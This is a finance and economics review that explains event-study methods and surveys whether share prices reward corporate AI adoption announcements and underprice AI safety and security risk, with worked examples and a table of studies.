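# Do Stock Markets Reward AI Adoption and Underprice AI Security and Safety Risk?

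## How event studies measure investors' reactions to news

Companies now routinely announce artificial intelligence (AI) projects, and some later have to announce that an AI system has leaked data, broken down or hurt someone. Investors buy and sell shares in response to both kinds of news. Finance researchers use the resulting price changes to estimate how much value investors attach to AI and how much they subtract for its failures. The underlying question is whether stock markets reward firms for deploying AI while underpricing its risks. Investors underprice a risk when the share price reflects less than the full cost that the firm's own shareholders should expect from it.

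The answer matters beyond the stock market because managers have reasons to watch their firm's share price. Many executives hold its shares and options, and a low price makes it more expensive to raise money by issuing new shares. Executives can also lose their jobs when the price falls. *Econometrics of Event Studies* (Kothari and Warner, 2006) treats a chief executive's departure after a steep fall in the share price and poor financial results as something investors can anticipate. If prices jump on news of AI deployment and barely move on news of AI failure, a manager who follows the price has a motive to deploy AI quickly and spend less on precautions.

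An AI adopter is a firm that uses AI in its products or operations, such as a bank with a chatbot on its website. An AI developer builds AI models and sells them. The same news can move their share prices in opposite directions, since a cheap new model cuts costs for adopters and takes sales from rival developers. AI security risk is the risk that someone attacks an AI system, that the system leaks data, or that it opens a way into other systems. For example, a thief might trick the bank's chatbot into revealing account details. AI safety risk is the risk that the system causes harm through error, misuse or unintended behaviour, such as giving an honest customer ruinous advice.

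### From a news item to an abnormal return

In an event study, a researcher estimates how much a piece of news moved a share price beyond what the market's movement explains. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, traces the method to 1933, when James Dolley counted how often prices rose and fell around 95 stock splits. The modern version dates from the late 1960s, and its basic design has changed little since.

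An event study starts by identifying day 0, the day the news reaches investors. Researchers often add a day on either side, which gives a three-day window written [-1,+1]. The day before captures reactions to leaks, while the day after gives investors time to understand the news and covers announcements made after the exchange has closed. *Event study methodologies in information systems research* (Konchitchki and O'Leary, 2011) surveys more than 50 studies of technology news, on subjects from software adoption to website outages and security breaches. Many of those studies used this window, though some extended it to ten days on either side.

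The researcher then needs to know how the share normally behaves. For this there is an estimation period, typically between 120 and 255 trading days, which ends before the window opens so that the event cannot distort the picture of normal behaviour. Over those days the researcher fits the market model:

R = a + bRm + e

R is the share's percentage change in price on a given day, including dividends, and Rm is the return on a broad index such as the S&P 500. The slope b measures how strongly the share moves with the index. If b is 1.2, a 1% rise in the index goes with a rise of about 1.2% in the share. The intercept a is the share's average return on a day when the index doesn't move, and e is the part of the return that the index doesn't explain. Ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a line to data, sets b equal to the covariance of R and Rm divided by the variance of Rm, and a equal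 to the mean of R minus b times the mean of Rm. The standard deviation of e, written s below, measures the share's ordinary daily noise.

With a and b in hand, the rest is subtraction and addition. The abnormal return (AR) on day t is the actual return minus the return that the model predicts from the index on that day:

AR(t) = R(t) − [a + bRm(t)]

The cumulative abnormal return, or CAR, is the sum of the abnormal returns over the window. To test whether it differs from zero, researchers divide it by its standard error, which for a window of L days is s√L. If the news had no effect, the ratio would fall outside the range from −1.96 to +1.96 only 5% of the time, so researchers call a result outside that range significant at the 5% level. The standard error formula assumes that abnormal returns on different days are independent and that the estimation period is long enough for errors in a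 and b to be negligible.

Suppose a software firm admits on day 0 that its AI assistant exposed customers' files. The estimation period gave a = 0.02%, b = 1.2 and s = 1.5%.

| Day | Index return | Expected share return | Actual share return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.50% | +0.62% | −0.40% | −1.02% |
| 0 | −1.00% | −1.18% | −4.00% | −2.82% |
| +1 | +0.30% | +0.38% | +0.90% | +0.52% |

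The CAR is −3.32% and its standard error is 1.5% × √3, or 2.60%, so the ratio of the two is −1.28. A move at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance in about one in five three-day periods. The event study therefore cannot rule out that the leak had no effect, even though a newspaper would report that the share had plunged 4% because of it.

Researchers therefore usually study more than one event. If they average N independent events with similar noise, the standard error shrinks to s√(L/N). MacKinlay demonstrates this with 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 firms in the Dow Jones index. For the 238 announcements that fell more than 2.5% short of analysts' forecasts, the average abnormal return on day 0 was only −0.68%, but the standard error was about 0.10%, so the drop was almost seven standard errors from zero. A fall of that size in any single firm's price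 would be indistinguishable from noise.

### What can mislead

The most common problem is news that leaks or is partly expected. In MacKinlay's data, the shares had already lost 0.86% relative to the market in the twenty trading days before the disappointing announcements, more than they lost on the day itself. A [-1,+1] window misses most of that earlier loss. A wider window captures more of it but makes effects much harder to detect. Kothari and Warner estimate that a sample of six ordinary stocks is enough to detect a 10% effect that falls on one known day, but a sample of 200 detects the same effect only 65% of the time if it is spread over six months. An AI failure that comes out in stages, through a customer's complaint, then a press report, then an admission by the firm, has no clear day 0 for an event study to use.

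Other news on the same day is harder to correct for. If a firm discloses a malfunction in the same statement as its quarterly profits, the single price change reflects both. *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation*, an article in the Texas Law Review, warns that the method has little ability to separate the effects of such bundled disclosures, which may cancel each other out. The effects of unrelated news should roughly average to zero in a large sample, but not if firms choose to release bad news alongside good.

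The formula s√(L/N) assumes that events are independent, but events that share a date are not. If one scandal hits twenty AI firms on the same morning, their shares fall together, partly for reasons unrelated to the scandal, and the market model removes only the movement of the whole market. With an average correlation r between the firms' abnormal returns, the true standard error is larger than the simple one by a factor of √[1 + (N − 1)r]. For 100 events and a correlation of just 0.05, that factor is 2.4. Kolari and Pynnönen (2010), in *Event Study Testing with Cross-sectional Correlation of Abnormal Returns*, found that even fairly low correlation produces far too many false positives when event dates cluster, and they built a test that accounts for it. Another remedy is to combine the affected firms into one portfolio and compare its return on the event day with its usual daily variation,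 which already includes the firms' shared movements.

A related problem arises when researchers compare firms with each other, for example to see whether those more exposed to AI gained more on the day of a product launch. Such firms also share exposure to everything else that happened that day. Cohn, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Past is Prologue*, found that relationships between returns and typical firm characteristics were significant at the 1% level on more than 20% of all days, compared with the 1% expected by chance.

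The event can also make the share more volatile. Investors who learn of a serious failure disagree about what it will cost, which makes the price swing. The value of s from the calmer estimation period is then too low for the event days, so the test finds significant effects too often. *Event-study methodology under conditions of event-induced variance* (Boehmer, Masumeci and Poulsen, 1991) showed that even a minor rise in variance is enough to cause this. Its correction includes the spread of abnormal returns across firms during the event in the standard error, so higher volatility makes a given average return less likely to be significant. The correction needs many firms, so it can't be used for a single case. These adjustments can overturn results. When *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* (Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues) corrected for both clustering and volatility, the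 average loss across all incidents was no longer statistically significant.

Finally, the market model may itself be wrong. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025) prove in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* that such errors bias the estimates, and that the bias grows in turbulent markets, over long windows and when the timing of events depends on market conditions. An error of 0.3 in b shifts the abnormal return by 0.15 percentage points when the index moves 0.5%, but by 1.8 points when it moves 6%. They reworked a study of firms with political connections to the man named US Treasury Secretary during the 2008 financial crisis, when returns exceeded 6% on several event days. The large gains in the original study disappeared when they compared the connected firms with a portfolio that had closely tracked them beforehand. They found the traditional method reliable for short windows and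 events with plausibly random timing. The timing of a hacker's break-in is probably closer to random than that of an AI announcement, since managers choose when to announce and may prefer a week when investors are keen on AI.

### The smallest loss a study can detect

An event study of a single event at one firm can detect only a large loss. If a big, fairly stable company's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5%, the standard error over three days is 2.60%, so the loss must be about 5.1% (1.96 standard errors) to be significant at the 5% level. For a firm worth $4 trillion, that is about $204 billion of market value, more than all but a few corporate disasters of any kind cost.

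Averaging across events reduces the average loss needed for statistical significance, as the table shows for a [-1,+1] window. The third column gives the true average loss that a study would detect four times out of five. This is a fairer measure of what researchers can expect to find, because a study would miss a true loss exactly at the significance threshold half the time. The last column gives the significance threshold for events whose abnormal returns have a correlation of 0.05.

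| Number of events | Average loss needed for significance | True loss detected 80% of the time | Loss needed for significance if events correlate at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

With 100 independent events, the threshold falls to about 0.5%, which is still $20 billion for a $4 trillion firm. If an AI failure costs such a firm $5 billion in fines, refunds and lost business, or 0.125% of its value, a researcher would need more than 1,600 independent failures of the same size before the average became significant. If the correlation between events is 0.05, no number of events would be enough, because the threshold never falls below about 1.1%.

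The assumed standard deviation of 1.5% is also low for most companies. Kothari and Warner found that the daily returns of US-listed firms between 1990 and 2002 had a mean standard deviation of 5.3%, before any adjustment for the market. Only the least volatile tenth of firms, at 1.4%, were close to the assumed figure. Smaller and more volatile firms lose a larger share of their value in a given accident, which makes the loss easier to detect, but their larger everyday price swings also obscure it.

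Low power also exaggerates the losses that studies report as significant. If the true loss from a type of failure is 3%, a single-event study of the stable firm above would find a significant loss only about one time in five, when chance pushed the measured loss past 5.1%. Every significant loss would therefore be an overestimate. *Bias-Corrected Estimation of Price Impact in Securities Litigation* (Dove, Heath and Heaton, 2019) identifies this bias in the single-firm studies that lawyers use in court. A large loss measured after one event at one company is likely to be an overestimate, and an insignificant result from such a study is weak evidence either way.

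### Why a small reaction does not prove underpricing

Even a precise estimate measures only what investors believed at the time, and they can be mistaken. The online textbook chapter *Event Studies* cites work by Ben-David and colleagues (2026), who found that the CARs of companies announcing a takeover had no correlation with the value the deals later created. So a small fall in share price after an AI failure may mean that investors underreacted. If they did, the affected shares should lag the market in the following months as the costs come in. That pattern is hard to establish, because small errors in the model of normal returns add up over long windows.

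The simplest alternative explanation is that the loss is small. A faulty chatbot that costs a large bank $20 million in refunds barely changes the bank's value, so a share price that hardly moves is correct.

Investors may also have expected trouble, in which case the news moves the price only by the part that surprises them. If they already put the probability of a failure at p, and the failure would take a fraction C off the firm's value, the price has fallen by pC before the news and falls by the remaining (1 − p)C after it. With C at 6% and p at one half, the CAR is −3%, although the price now reflects the full 6% loss. Likewise, a firm that falsely repeats that its systems are safe tells investors nothing new, so its share price does not move on the day of the statement, and the effect becomes visible only when the truth comes out.

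The remaining possibility is that other people bear the loss. Suppose a model built by a $4 trillion developer does $10 billion of damage to strangers, and the developer ends up paying $1 billion of it. The other $9 billion is an external cost, a harm to people outside the firm that the firm does not pay for. Shareholders have lost $1 billion, or 0.025% of the company's value, so a 0.025% fall in the share price reflects their loss exactly. Fuller disclosure would not change the price, because even investors who knew every detail of the accident would have no reason to mark the shares down further.

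## Why a firm that follows its share price may spend too little on safety

A developer that pays for only a tenth of the damage it causes has a weak reason to prevent that damage. Its managers will compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it spares their shareholders, and if they follow the share price, they will count only the part of that saving that investors notice. They may therefore reject a worthwhile safeguard because other people bear the harm, or because investors misjudge the part that shareholders bear.

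### A worked example

Suppose a $4 million safeguard would cut the chance of a serious incident with a firm's AI system this year from 2% to 0.5%. An incident would do $1,000 million of damage to the firm and everyone else combined, so the safeguard would prevent an expected $15 million of damage (1.5% of $1,000 million). That is more than the safeguard costs, so a firm that counted everyone's losses would buy it.

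If the firm bears only $200 million of the damage, through compensation, repairs and lost customers, the safeguard saves its shareholders $3 million and costs them $4 million. They are better off without it, even if every investor knows all these numbers. If the firm bears $400 million, the safeguard saves them $6 million, so they should want it. But if investors recognise only half of that benefit, buying the safeguard lowers the firm's market value by $1 million, and a manager who follows the share price won't buy it.

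| Loss the firm bears | Saving to shareholders | Saving investors see | Effect on market value of buying | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200m | $3m | $3m | −$1m | Liability or regulation |
| $400m | $6m | $6m | +$2m | (The firm already buys) |
| $400m | $6m | $3m | −$1m | Disclosure |

The safeguard breaks even for shareholders when the loss to the firm is about $267 million. If the loss is smaller, shareholders lose money on the safeguard however well informed they are, so only a law that makes the firm pay more, or that requires the safeguard, will help. The problem in that case is an external cost. In the bottom row the problem is underpricing, and giving investors credible information about what the safeguard does would be enough. A manager in that row may reject the safeguard even if they also care about the firm's true value. If they give today's price a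 weight of w and the true value a weight of 1 − w, they expect a gain of 2 − 3w million dollars from buying the safeguard, which is negative once w exceeds two thirds.

The two problems can also offset each other. If investors wrongly believe that the firm in the top row would lose $300 million, they will reward it for buying the safeguard. Accurate disclosure would then lead the firm to drop the safeguard.

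### Harm that falls on other people

Magill, Quinzii and Rochet (2015), in *A Theory of the Stakeholder Corporation*, derive the external-cost problem for large firms in general. A large firm's decisions create risks for its workers and customers, and because shareholders don't bear those losses, the firm spends too little on preventing them. As a remedy, they propose instructing firms to maximise the combined welfare of shareholders, workers and customers.

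AI makes the problem worse because its harms can be diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by international experts, notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety in such cases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents, gives the example of deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. Facebook bears little of the victims' losses, partly because the law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post.

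The usual counterargument is that a firm that sells an unsafe product loses trust and future sales. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) accepts that this could give firms a stronger reason to invest in safety than short-term competition suggests, but it found no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this reply mathematically. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each agency over fees. The agencies can add their own safety training before they decide how much to sell. A chatbot that gives a customer bad legal advice damages the agency's reputation or brings a penalty, and extra training data makes such accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.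 A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which helps it take sales from its rivals. The agencies therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profits. The provider may spend too little, because its fees capture only part of the value that its training creates for the agencies.

So competition doesn't always discourage safety, and the shortfall may lie more with AI developers than with AI adopters. But the model counts only the accident costs that reach the agencies, and Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. The reputational argument has the same limit, because it relies on customers leaving when they lose trust, and the victim of a scam advertisement may not be a customer.

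### Shareholders who own the victims too

Many investors own a small piece of nearly every listed company, so when one company harms another, they own shares in both. Hansen and Lott (1996), in *Externalities and Corporate Objectives in a World with Diversified Shareholder/Consumers*, argue that such shareholders want each company to maximise the value of the whole portfolio rather than its own value. This means taking account of the damage it does to other companies.

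In the safeguard example, suppose the firm bears $200 million of the damage, other listed companies bear $400 million, and private individuals bear $400 million. An index fund that owns the same fraction of every listed company would count the $600 million loss to the firm and the other listed companies. For its portfolio, the safeguard saves $9 million, well above its $4 million cost. The safeguard would still be worth buying if only $67 million of the outside damage fell on other listed companies. This could matter a good deal for AI security, since a flaw in a widely used model may expose thousands of corporate customers at once.

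Harm to individuals affects diversified owners' returns only if it eventually costs some listed company money. Even when these owners want a safeguard, skipping it still raises the firm's profits, and the share price depends on those profits regardless of who owns the shares. Diversified owners therefore have to use votes and private pressure to get managers to act against what would raise the share price. Condon (2019), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, argues that they can do so in certain circumstances, and that minority shareholders who together hold a majority may direct a firm away from maximising profit. The same owners would also gain if the companies they hold stopped competing on price, so it isn't obvious that the public should want them to have more influence.

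### Losses larger than the firm

A court can order a firm to pay for all the harm it causes, but the firm can't pay more than it owns, and limited liability protects its shareholders from having to pay the rest. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this affects precautions. Under strict liability, where whoever causes the harm pays regardless of fault, an injurer takes too little care whenever its assets are smaller than the harm. Under a negligence rule, where an injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, its assets must be lower still before it takes too little care.

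In the safeguard example, suppose the law makes the firm strictly liable for the full $1,000 million, but the firm has only $150 million. An incident would cost it $150 million, so the safeguard saves it an expected $2.25 million. That is less than the safeguard's price, so the firm doesn't buy it. The firm would need about $267 million of assets for the safeguard to be worth buying. Now suppose that courts use a negligence rule and accept the safeguard as reasonable care. Buying it then frees the firm from liability, which removes the 2% chance of losing everything instead of reducing it to 0.5%. Under this rule, the firm will buy the safeguard if it has more than $200 million.

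A $4 trillion developer can pay for almost any accident short of a catastrophe. The cap on what a firm can lose matters more for start-ups, and for a large firm that puts a risky product into a subsidiary with little money. Shavell (2005) studied two remedies, requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets and requiring them to buy liability insurance. Insurance restores the incentive to take precautions if the insurer can check them and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer can't, the firm pays the same premium whether it is careful or not, and has even less reason to buy safeguards than it would without insurance.

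### Silence about bad news

External costs and limited liability could lead a firm to spend too little on safety even if investors knew everything. Underpricing requires that investors lack some information. The natural suspicion is that firms keep quiet about their failures, but economists have a strong argument that silence shouldn't mislead investors.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of closed boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie, and buyers know that he knows the number. If he says a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude it holds exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number. Milgrom (1981), in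 *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who chooses which data about a product to reveal. Buyers treat any missing data as bad news, so he reveals everything.

On this reasoning, a firm that published no safety tests would trade as if it had failed them, and a ban on lying would be enough to keep investors informed. But Grossman assumes that checking a statement costs nothing. A buyer can check a diamond's weight, but a claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world" is too vague to check. A claim that an AI system is safe looks more like the doctor's. Milgrom points out that buyers in the basic model can, in effect, detect when the salesman is holding something back. In another version, buyers can absorb only a few of the salesman's many data points, and he shows them the most favourable ones.

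The argument also holds only if buyers know that the seller is informed. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news that would move the share price but wouldn't affect the firm's future earnings. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, restates one mechanism from that paper. If investors can't tell a manager with a bad result from a manager with no result, a manager with a bad result can stay silent and be taken for one with no result.

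Suppose a firm may be worth anything from zero to $100 million, with every value equally likely, depending on how safe its AI product is. There is a 50% chance that the manager has tested the product and knows the firm's value. Managers who know that the value is above about $41 million disclose it, and the rest stay silent. Investors value every silent firm at about $41 million, because the silent firms include both untested firms, worth $50 million on average, and firms whose managers know the value is below the cut-off, worth about $21 million on average. If investors are 90% sure that the manager has tested the product, the cut-off drops to about $24 million. If they are certain, it drops to zero and every manager discloses, which is Grossman's result.

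This weakens the incentive to spend on safety as well as the incentive to talk about it. In the even-chance case, a manager could raise the firm's true value from $10 million to $40 million by making the product safer without changing today's share price, because the firm trades at $41 million either way.

Making silent firms pay damages when the truth comes out may lead them to disclose less. In Dye's 2015 model, damages are proportional to the amount by which the buyer overpaid, and over a wide range of conditions, larger damages reduce disclosure. Buyers who expect compensation if the seller turns out to have hidden something will pay more when the seller says nothing, which makes silence more attractive. The result depends on expected damages staying below the overpayment, so a sufficiently harsh penalty could still increase disclosure.

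### Work that is hard to measure

Even inside the firm, it's hard to tell who has been careful. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employees with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one of their examples, a teacher's pay depends on students' test scores in basic skills. Critics fear that the teacher will work harder on those skills and neglect what the test doesn't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

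In the model, an employee divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The wage is a fixed amount plus a reward for each unit of measured output. Effort is equally tiring on either task, so any positive reward leads the employee to put all their effort into the measured one. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract pays only a fixed wage. This holds even if the employee doesn't mind risk, but it assumes that people will do some work without a bonus.

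Preventing rare accidents is an extreme case of unmeasured work. In the safeguard example, a team has a 98% chance of a year without an incident if it skips the safeguard, and a 99.5% chance if it installs it. A clean record is therefore almost no evidence of care, while everyone can see whether the product launched on time. Aghion and Stein (2008) extend the idea to the stock market by treating a firm's choice between faster sales growth and higher profit margins as a multitask problem. They suggest that investors can also shift their emphasis between the two. If investors currently emphasize AI launches, managers have a reason to move effort from testing to launches.

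Owners who understand the problem can use Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies, which are weaker bonuses, closer monitoring of quality, and separate jobs for measurable and unmeasurable tasks. Firms seem to use them. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profits, whereas franchisees, who own the long-term value of their restaurants, paid the chain at most 10% of sales. An AI developer could similarly pay its safety testers a fixed salary and keep them apart from the team that earns bonuses for launches. However, the contracts in the model maximise the combined gain of employer and employee, so owners who design pay this way will protect safety only to the extent that accidents cost them money.

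### Managers who care about today's price

A board can weaken the incentive created by a chief executive's bonus more easily than it can protect the executive from a falling share price. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed that pressure from the share price can distort decisions even if investors are never fooled.

In Stein's model, part of a firm's earnings lasts and part is temporary. Investors see only the total, and use it to forecast future earnings. Managers can secretly raise this year's earnings by cutting a worthwhile investment, which reduces next year's earnings by more than the investment would have cost. They want a high price today because they will sell some of their shares at that price, or because they fear a takeover. They keep cutting until the return on the next investment in line reaches a hurdle rate h:

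1 + h = [(1 + r)/(1 − m)] × (1 + mg/r)

Here r is the return that shareholders require, m is the fraction of their shares that managers sell at today's price, and g is how much an extra dollar of earnings today raises investors' forecast of earnings in every later year. If m is zero, the hurdle rate h equals r, and managers make every investment that shareholders would want. If r is 10%, m is 20% and g is 0.1, the hurdle rate is 65%. A safeguard that costs $4 million and saves the firm $6 million a year later returns 50%, so these managers would skip it. If they sold only 10% of their shares at today's price, the hurdle rate would be 34% and they would buy the safeguard.

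Investors expect the cuts and discount reported earnings accordingly, so the share price is right. But if a manager restored the spending, the firm would report lower earnings and investors would still discount them. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. It would be better if managers never cut and investors never suspected them of it, but once investors trusted the earnings, each manager could gain by cutting.

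The result depends on investors not being able to see the cut. They can see a new factory, but temporary extra spending on client service is hidden in operating costs, and the cost of an extra month of testing can be too. Publishing a reliable figure for safety spending would therefore weaken the temptation to cut it, although investors in this model already price shares correctly. Stein also expects the problem to be smaller in start-ups, whose current earnings reveal little about their future, than in mature companies. If so, a profitable bank with a chatbot would face more pressure than an AI developer that has never made a profit.

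Stein offers one suggestive case. Analog Devices, a semiconductor company, financed small technology firms through a subsidiary, and their losses didn't appear in its earnings until an accounting change in 1985. Its annual investment in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its in-house research budget kept growing.

The economist Michael Jensen took the opposite view, that managers neglect the long term when they care too little about the share price. An efficient market will value a good investment as soon as the firm makes it. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains why this is true in a perfect market even when shareholders are impatient. A trader who sells next week still gains from an investment that pays off in ten years, because the share price rises now. The argument is sound for investments that investors can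 see and evaluate, but they can't do this for much of the work of making an AI system safe.

Jensen also cited John McConnell and Chris Muscarella's finding that, outside the oil industry, share prices rose when companies announced increases in investment. He inferred that managers had no reason to hold investment back. But Stein's model predicts the same rise. If managers approve only projects that return at least 65%, each project they announce is better news than one from a firm that accepts 10%, so prices should rise more when managers are underinvesting. By the same logic, a jump in a firm's share price when it announces new safety spending wouldn't show that firms spend enough on safety.

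## Event studies of AI adoption announcements

If investors reward AI adoption, a firm's share price should rise when it announces an AI project. Researchers have tested this in the United States, Britain, the rest of Europe, China and Indonesia. In most of their samples, the average reaction was slightly negative or too small to distinguish from zero.

### Announcements before ChatGPT

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late November 2022, and soon nearly every investor was discussing AI. Investors who saw earlier AI adoption announcements knew much less about the technology.

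The most negative reaction comes from this earlier period. *Impact of artificial intelligence investment on firm value* (Lui, Lee and Ngai, 2022) covers 119 AI investment announcements by 62 listed US firms. Their shares fell an average of 1.77% on the day. Firms outside manufacturing lost more, as did firms with weak information technology or low credit ratings.

Chance is unlikely to explain a fall of that size. If each share's daily noise was 1.5%, the average over 119 announcements has a standard error of only 0.14%. The cost of the projects doesn't explain it well either. A firm worth $10 billion would have lost $177 million in a day, which is more than many companies would lose even if they spent their whole AI project budget and got nothing back. Investors may have taken the announcement as news about the rest of the business, for example that the firm's existing systems were out of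 date and would be expensive to fix. This would fit the larger losses at firms with weak technology. But 62 firms is a small group, and the next most negative average, from Europe, is only a tenth as large.

A bigger American sample shows no average reaction. It consists of 341 announcements of new products containing AI, which 77 S&P 500 companies made between 2009 and 2018. It excludes software, financial and utility companies, so most of the announcements came from manufacturers. The average CAR[-2,+2] was −0.01%, with 173 positive reactions and 168 negative ones.

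The standard deviation of these reactions was 3.1%, and the standard error of their average was 0.17%. The average firm in the sample was worth about $110 billion, so a typical AI product would have had to add or remove about $360 million of value for the effect to be statistically significant. That is more than a smarter braking system, for example, is likely to be worth to a carmaker.

The researchers took the wide spread of reactions as a sign that investors expect some firms to profit from AI and others not to. They contrasted Ford, whose shares dropped 4.7% when it announced work on self-driving delivery vehicles in February 2018, with General Motors, whose shares rose 4.6% on a similar announcement that October. But most of the spread could have nothing to do with AI. If a large company's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.4%, noise alone produces a standard deviation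 of 3.1% over five days.

A comparison between similar firms gave a more favourable result. *The impact of artificial intelligence adoption for business-to-business marketing on shareholder reaction* (Zhan, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examines companies that use AI to sell to other businesses. MasterCard, for instance, used it to give small merchants information about their market share and competitors. The study covers 89 announcements of AI adoption for this purpose by US-listed companies between 2011 and 2020. It matches 87 of the adopters with companies that made no such announcement but were similar in size, debt, profitability, research spending and other respects.

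Over the day before the announcement and the day itself, the adopters' stocks outperformed those of their matches by roughly 0.9 percentage points (a standardised coefficient of about 0.16). Matching removes the effect of anything that moved large, research-heavy companies in general on those days. It can't remove the effect of timing, since the adopters chose when to announce and may have had other good news that week. The statistical evidence is also thin, as the simple difference between the groups is significant only at the 10% level and reaches the 5% level only after controlling for other firm characteristics.

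### Announcements since ChatGPT

*Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?* (Keil, Martin and Schiereck, 2026) has the largest sample, with 526 announcements by members of the STOXX Europe 600 index between 2015 and 2024. The average return over three days was −0.176%, a loss of about €35 million for a company worth €20 billion. This is statistically significant, but close to the smallest effect that a sample of this size can detect. Reactions were less negative after ChatGPT's release.

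*The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns* (Kurter and Bhatti, 2025) found no clear effect in Britain. It examined 138 announcements between 2019 and 2023 by 53 companies in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest firms on the London Stock Exchange. The average abnormal return on the announcement day was +0.114%, which wasn't significant. *Pengaruh Pengumuman Investasi Artificial Intelligence Terhadap Nilai Pasar Perusahaan* (Cahyadhi, 2026), a student thesis, also found no significant average cumulative abnormal return (CAR) for 107 Indonesian announcements between 2019 and 2025, although negative reactions outnumbered positive ones in the medium-length window.

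China is the exception. *Impact of AI Adoption Announcements on Stock Returns in the Chinese Market* (Chen, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, studied 104 announcements between February and August 2025, when Chinese companies were rushing to adopt new language models. The average CAR over the announcement day and the next five trading days was 4.4%. The median was only 0.5%, so a minority of announcements with large gains produced most of the average.

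Even this gain is uncertain. It is 3.3 standard errors from zero if the announcements are independent, but all 104 fell within seven months of intense interest in AI. An average correlation of 0.02 between their returns would make the result insignificant. By the twentieth trading day the average gain had shrunk to 2.3%, which wasn't significant even assuming independence. With a simpler model of normal returns, which ignores firm size and the ratio of price to book value, the 20-day gain was 4.1% and still significant. Prices had also started to rise in the five days before the announcements, perhaps because the news leaked or because companies made their announcements when their shares were already popular.

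| Period | Study | Sample | Years | Window | Average CAR | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT | Lui and colleagues | US, 119 announcements, 62 firms | Before 2022 | Day 0 | −1.77% | Yes |
| Before ChatGPT | Study of new products with AI | US, 341 announcements, 77 firms | 2009–2018 | [-2,+2] | −0.01% | No |
| Before ChatGPT | Zhan and colleagues | US-listed, 87 adopters and 87 matched firms | 2011–2020 | [-1,0] | About 0.9 points above matched firms | Yes |
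| Before and after | Kurter and Bhatti | UK, 138 announcements, 53 firms | 2019–2023 | Day 0 | +0.114% | No |
| Before and after | Keil and colleagues | Europe, 526 announcements | 2015–2024 | Three days | −0.176% | Yes |
| Before and after | Cahyadhi (student thesis) | Indonesia, 107 announcements | 2019–2025 | Several | Indistinguishable from zero | No |
| After ChatGPT | Chen (student thesis) | China, 104 announcements | February–August 2025 | [0,+5] | +4.4% | Yes |
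| After ChatGPT | Chen (student thesis) | The same | The same | [0,+20] | +2.3% | No |

The American product announcements, the British sample and the European sample together contain about 1,000 announcements by large companies. The average stock reaction, weighted by the number of announcements in each sample, is about −0.08%. This figure is rough because the event windows differ, but it makes a general reward of even half a percent unlikely.

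Share prices may barely react to an AI announcement even when investors value the project, because they may have expected it already. If they think a bank is 90% likely to adopt an AI system that would add 1% to its value, the announcement can raise the share price by only 0.1%. Evidence of the other 0.9% would have to come from the longer-run returns of AI-exposed companies.

### What separates gains from losses

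An average near zero can hide gains at some firms and losses at others, so researchers have looked for traits that separate the two groups. Their findings often conflict. Lui and colleagues found that firms with low credit ratings lost more in their American sample, while Kurter and Bhatti found significant losses at firms with high credit ratings in Britain.

The effect of firm size is also unclear. Larger British firms did worse than smaller ones, while in Indonesia size made no significant difference. The abstract of Chen's thesis reports stronger gains for small Chinese firms, but the regressions in the thesis mostly show the reverse, with small firms' returns 7 to 9 percentage points lower than those of middle-sized firms over the first six days.

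In some samples, the market's reaction depended on what the AI was for, but the favored use varied. Cahyadhi found that Indonesian investors responded better to back-office systems than to systems that deal with customers. In China, AI in products and services for customers brought gains about 8 points higher than other uses, mainly because of systems built for a particular industry. Among the American product announcements, fully autonomous AI did no better on average than AI that assists people.

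Industry seems to matter too, though each study divides industries differently. Cahyadhi found that the market reacted better in sectors that already rely heavily on digital technology. Zhan and colleagues found that American adopters gained more in industries with unpredictable sales, and less if they had many business customers.

Chance would produce conflicts like these. If a researcher splits 100 announcements by fairly stable firms into two equal groups, the groups' average three-day returns must differ by about one percentage point for the difference to be statistically significant. That is several times larger than most of the overall averages in the table. If the researcher tests ten unrelated traits that make no difference, at least one has a 40% chance of looking significant at the 5% level.

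Specific announcements have been the most consistently associated with better stock market reactions. Keil and colleagues found less negative reactions when European companies named a particular AI technology or worked with an AI specialist. In China, announcements of completed projects did 12 to 15 percentage points better over the 20-day window than announcements of projects still in development or only planned, although there was no clear difference in the first six days. Investors have reason to care about such details because it is hard to estimate future profits from a vague announcement.

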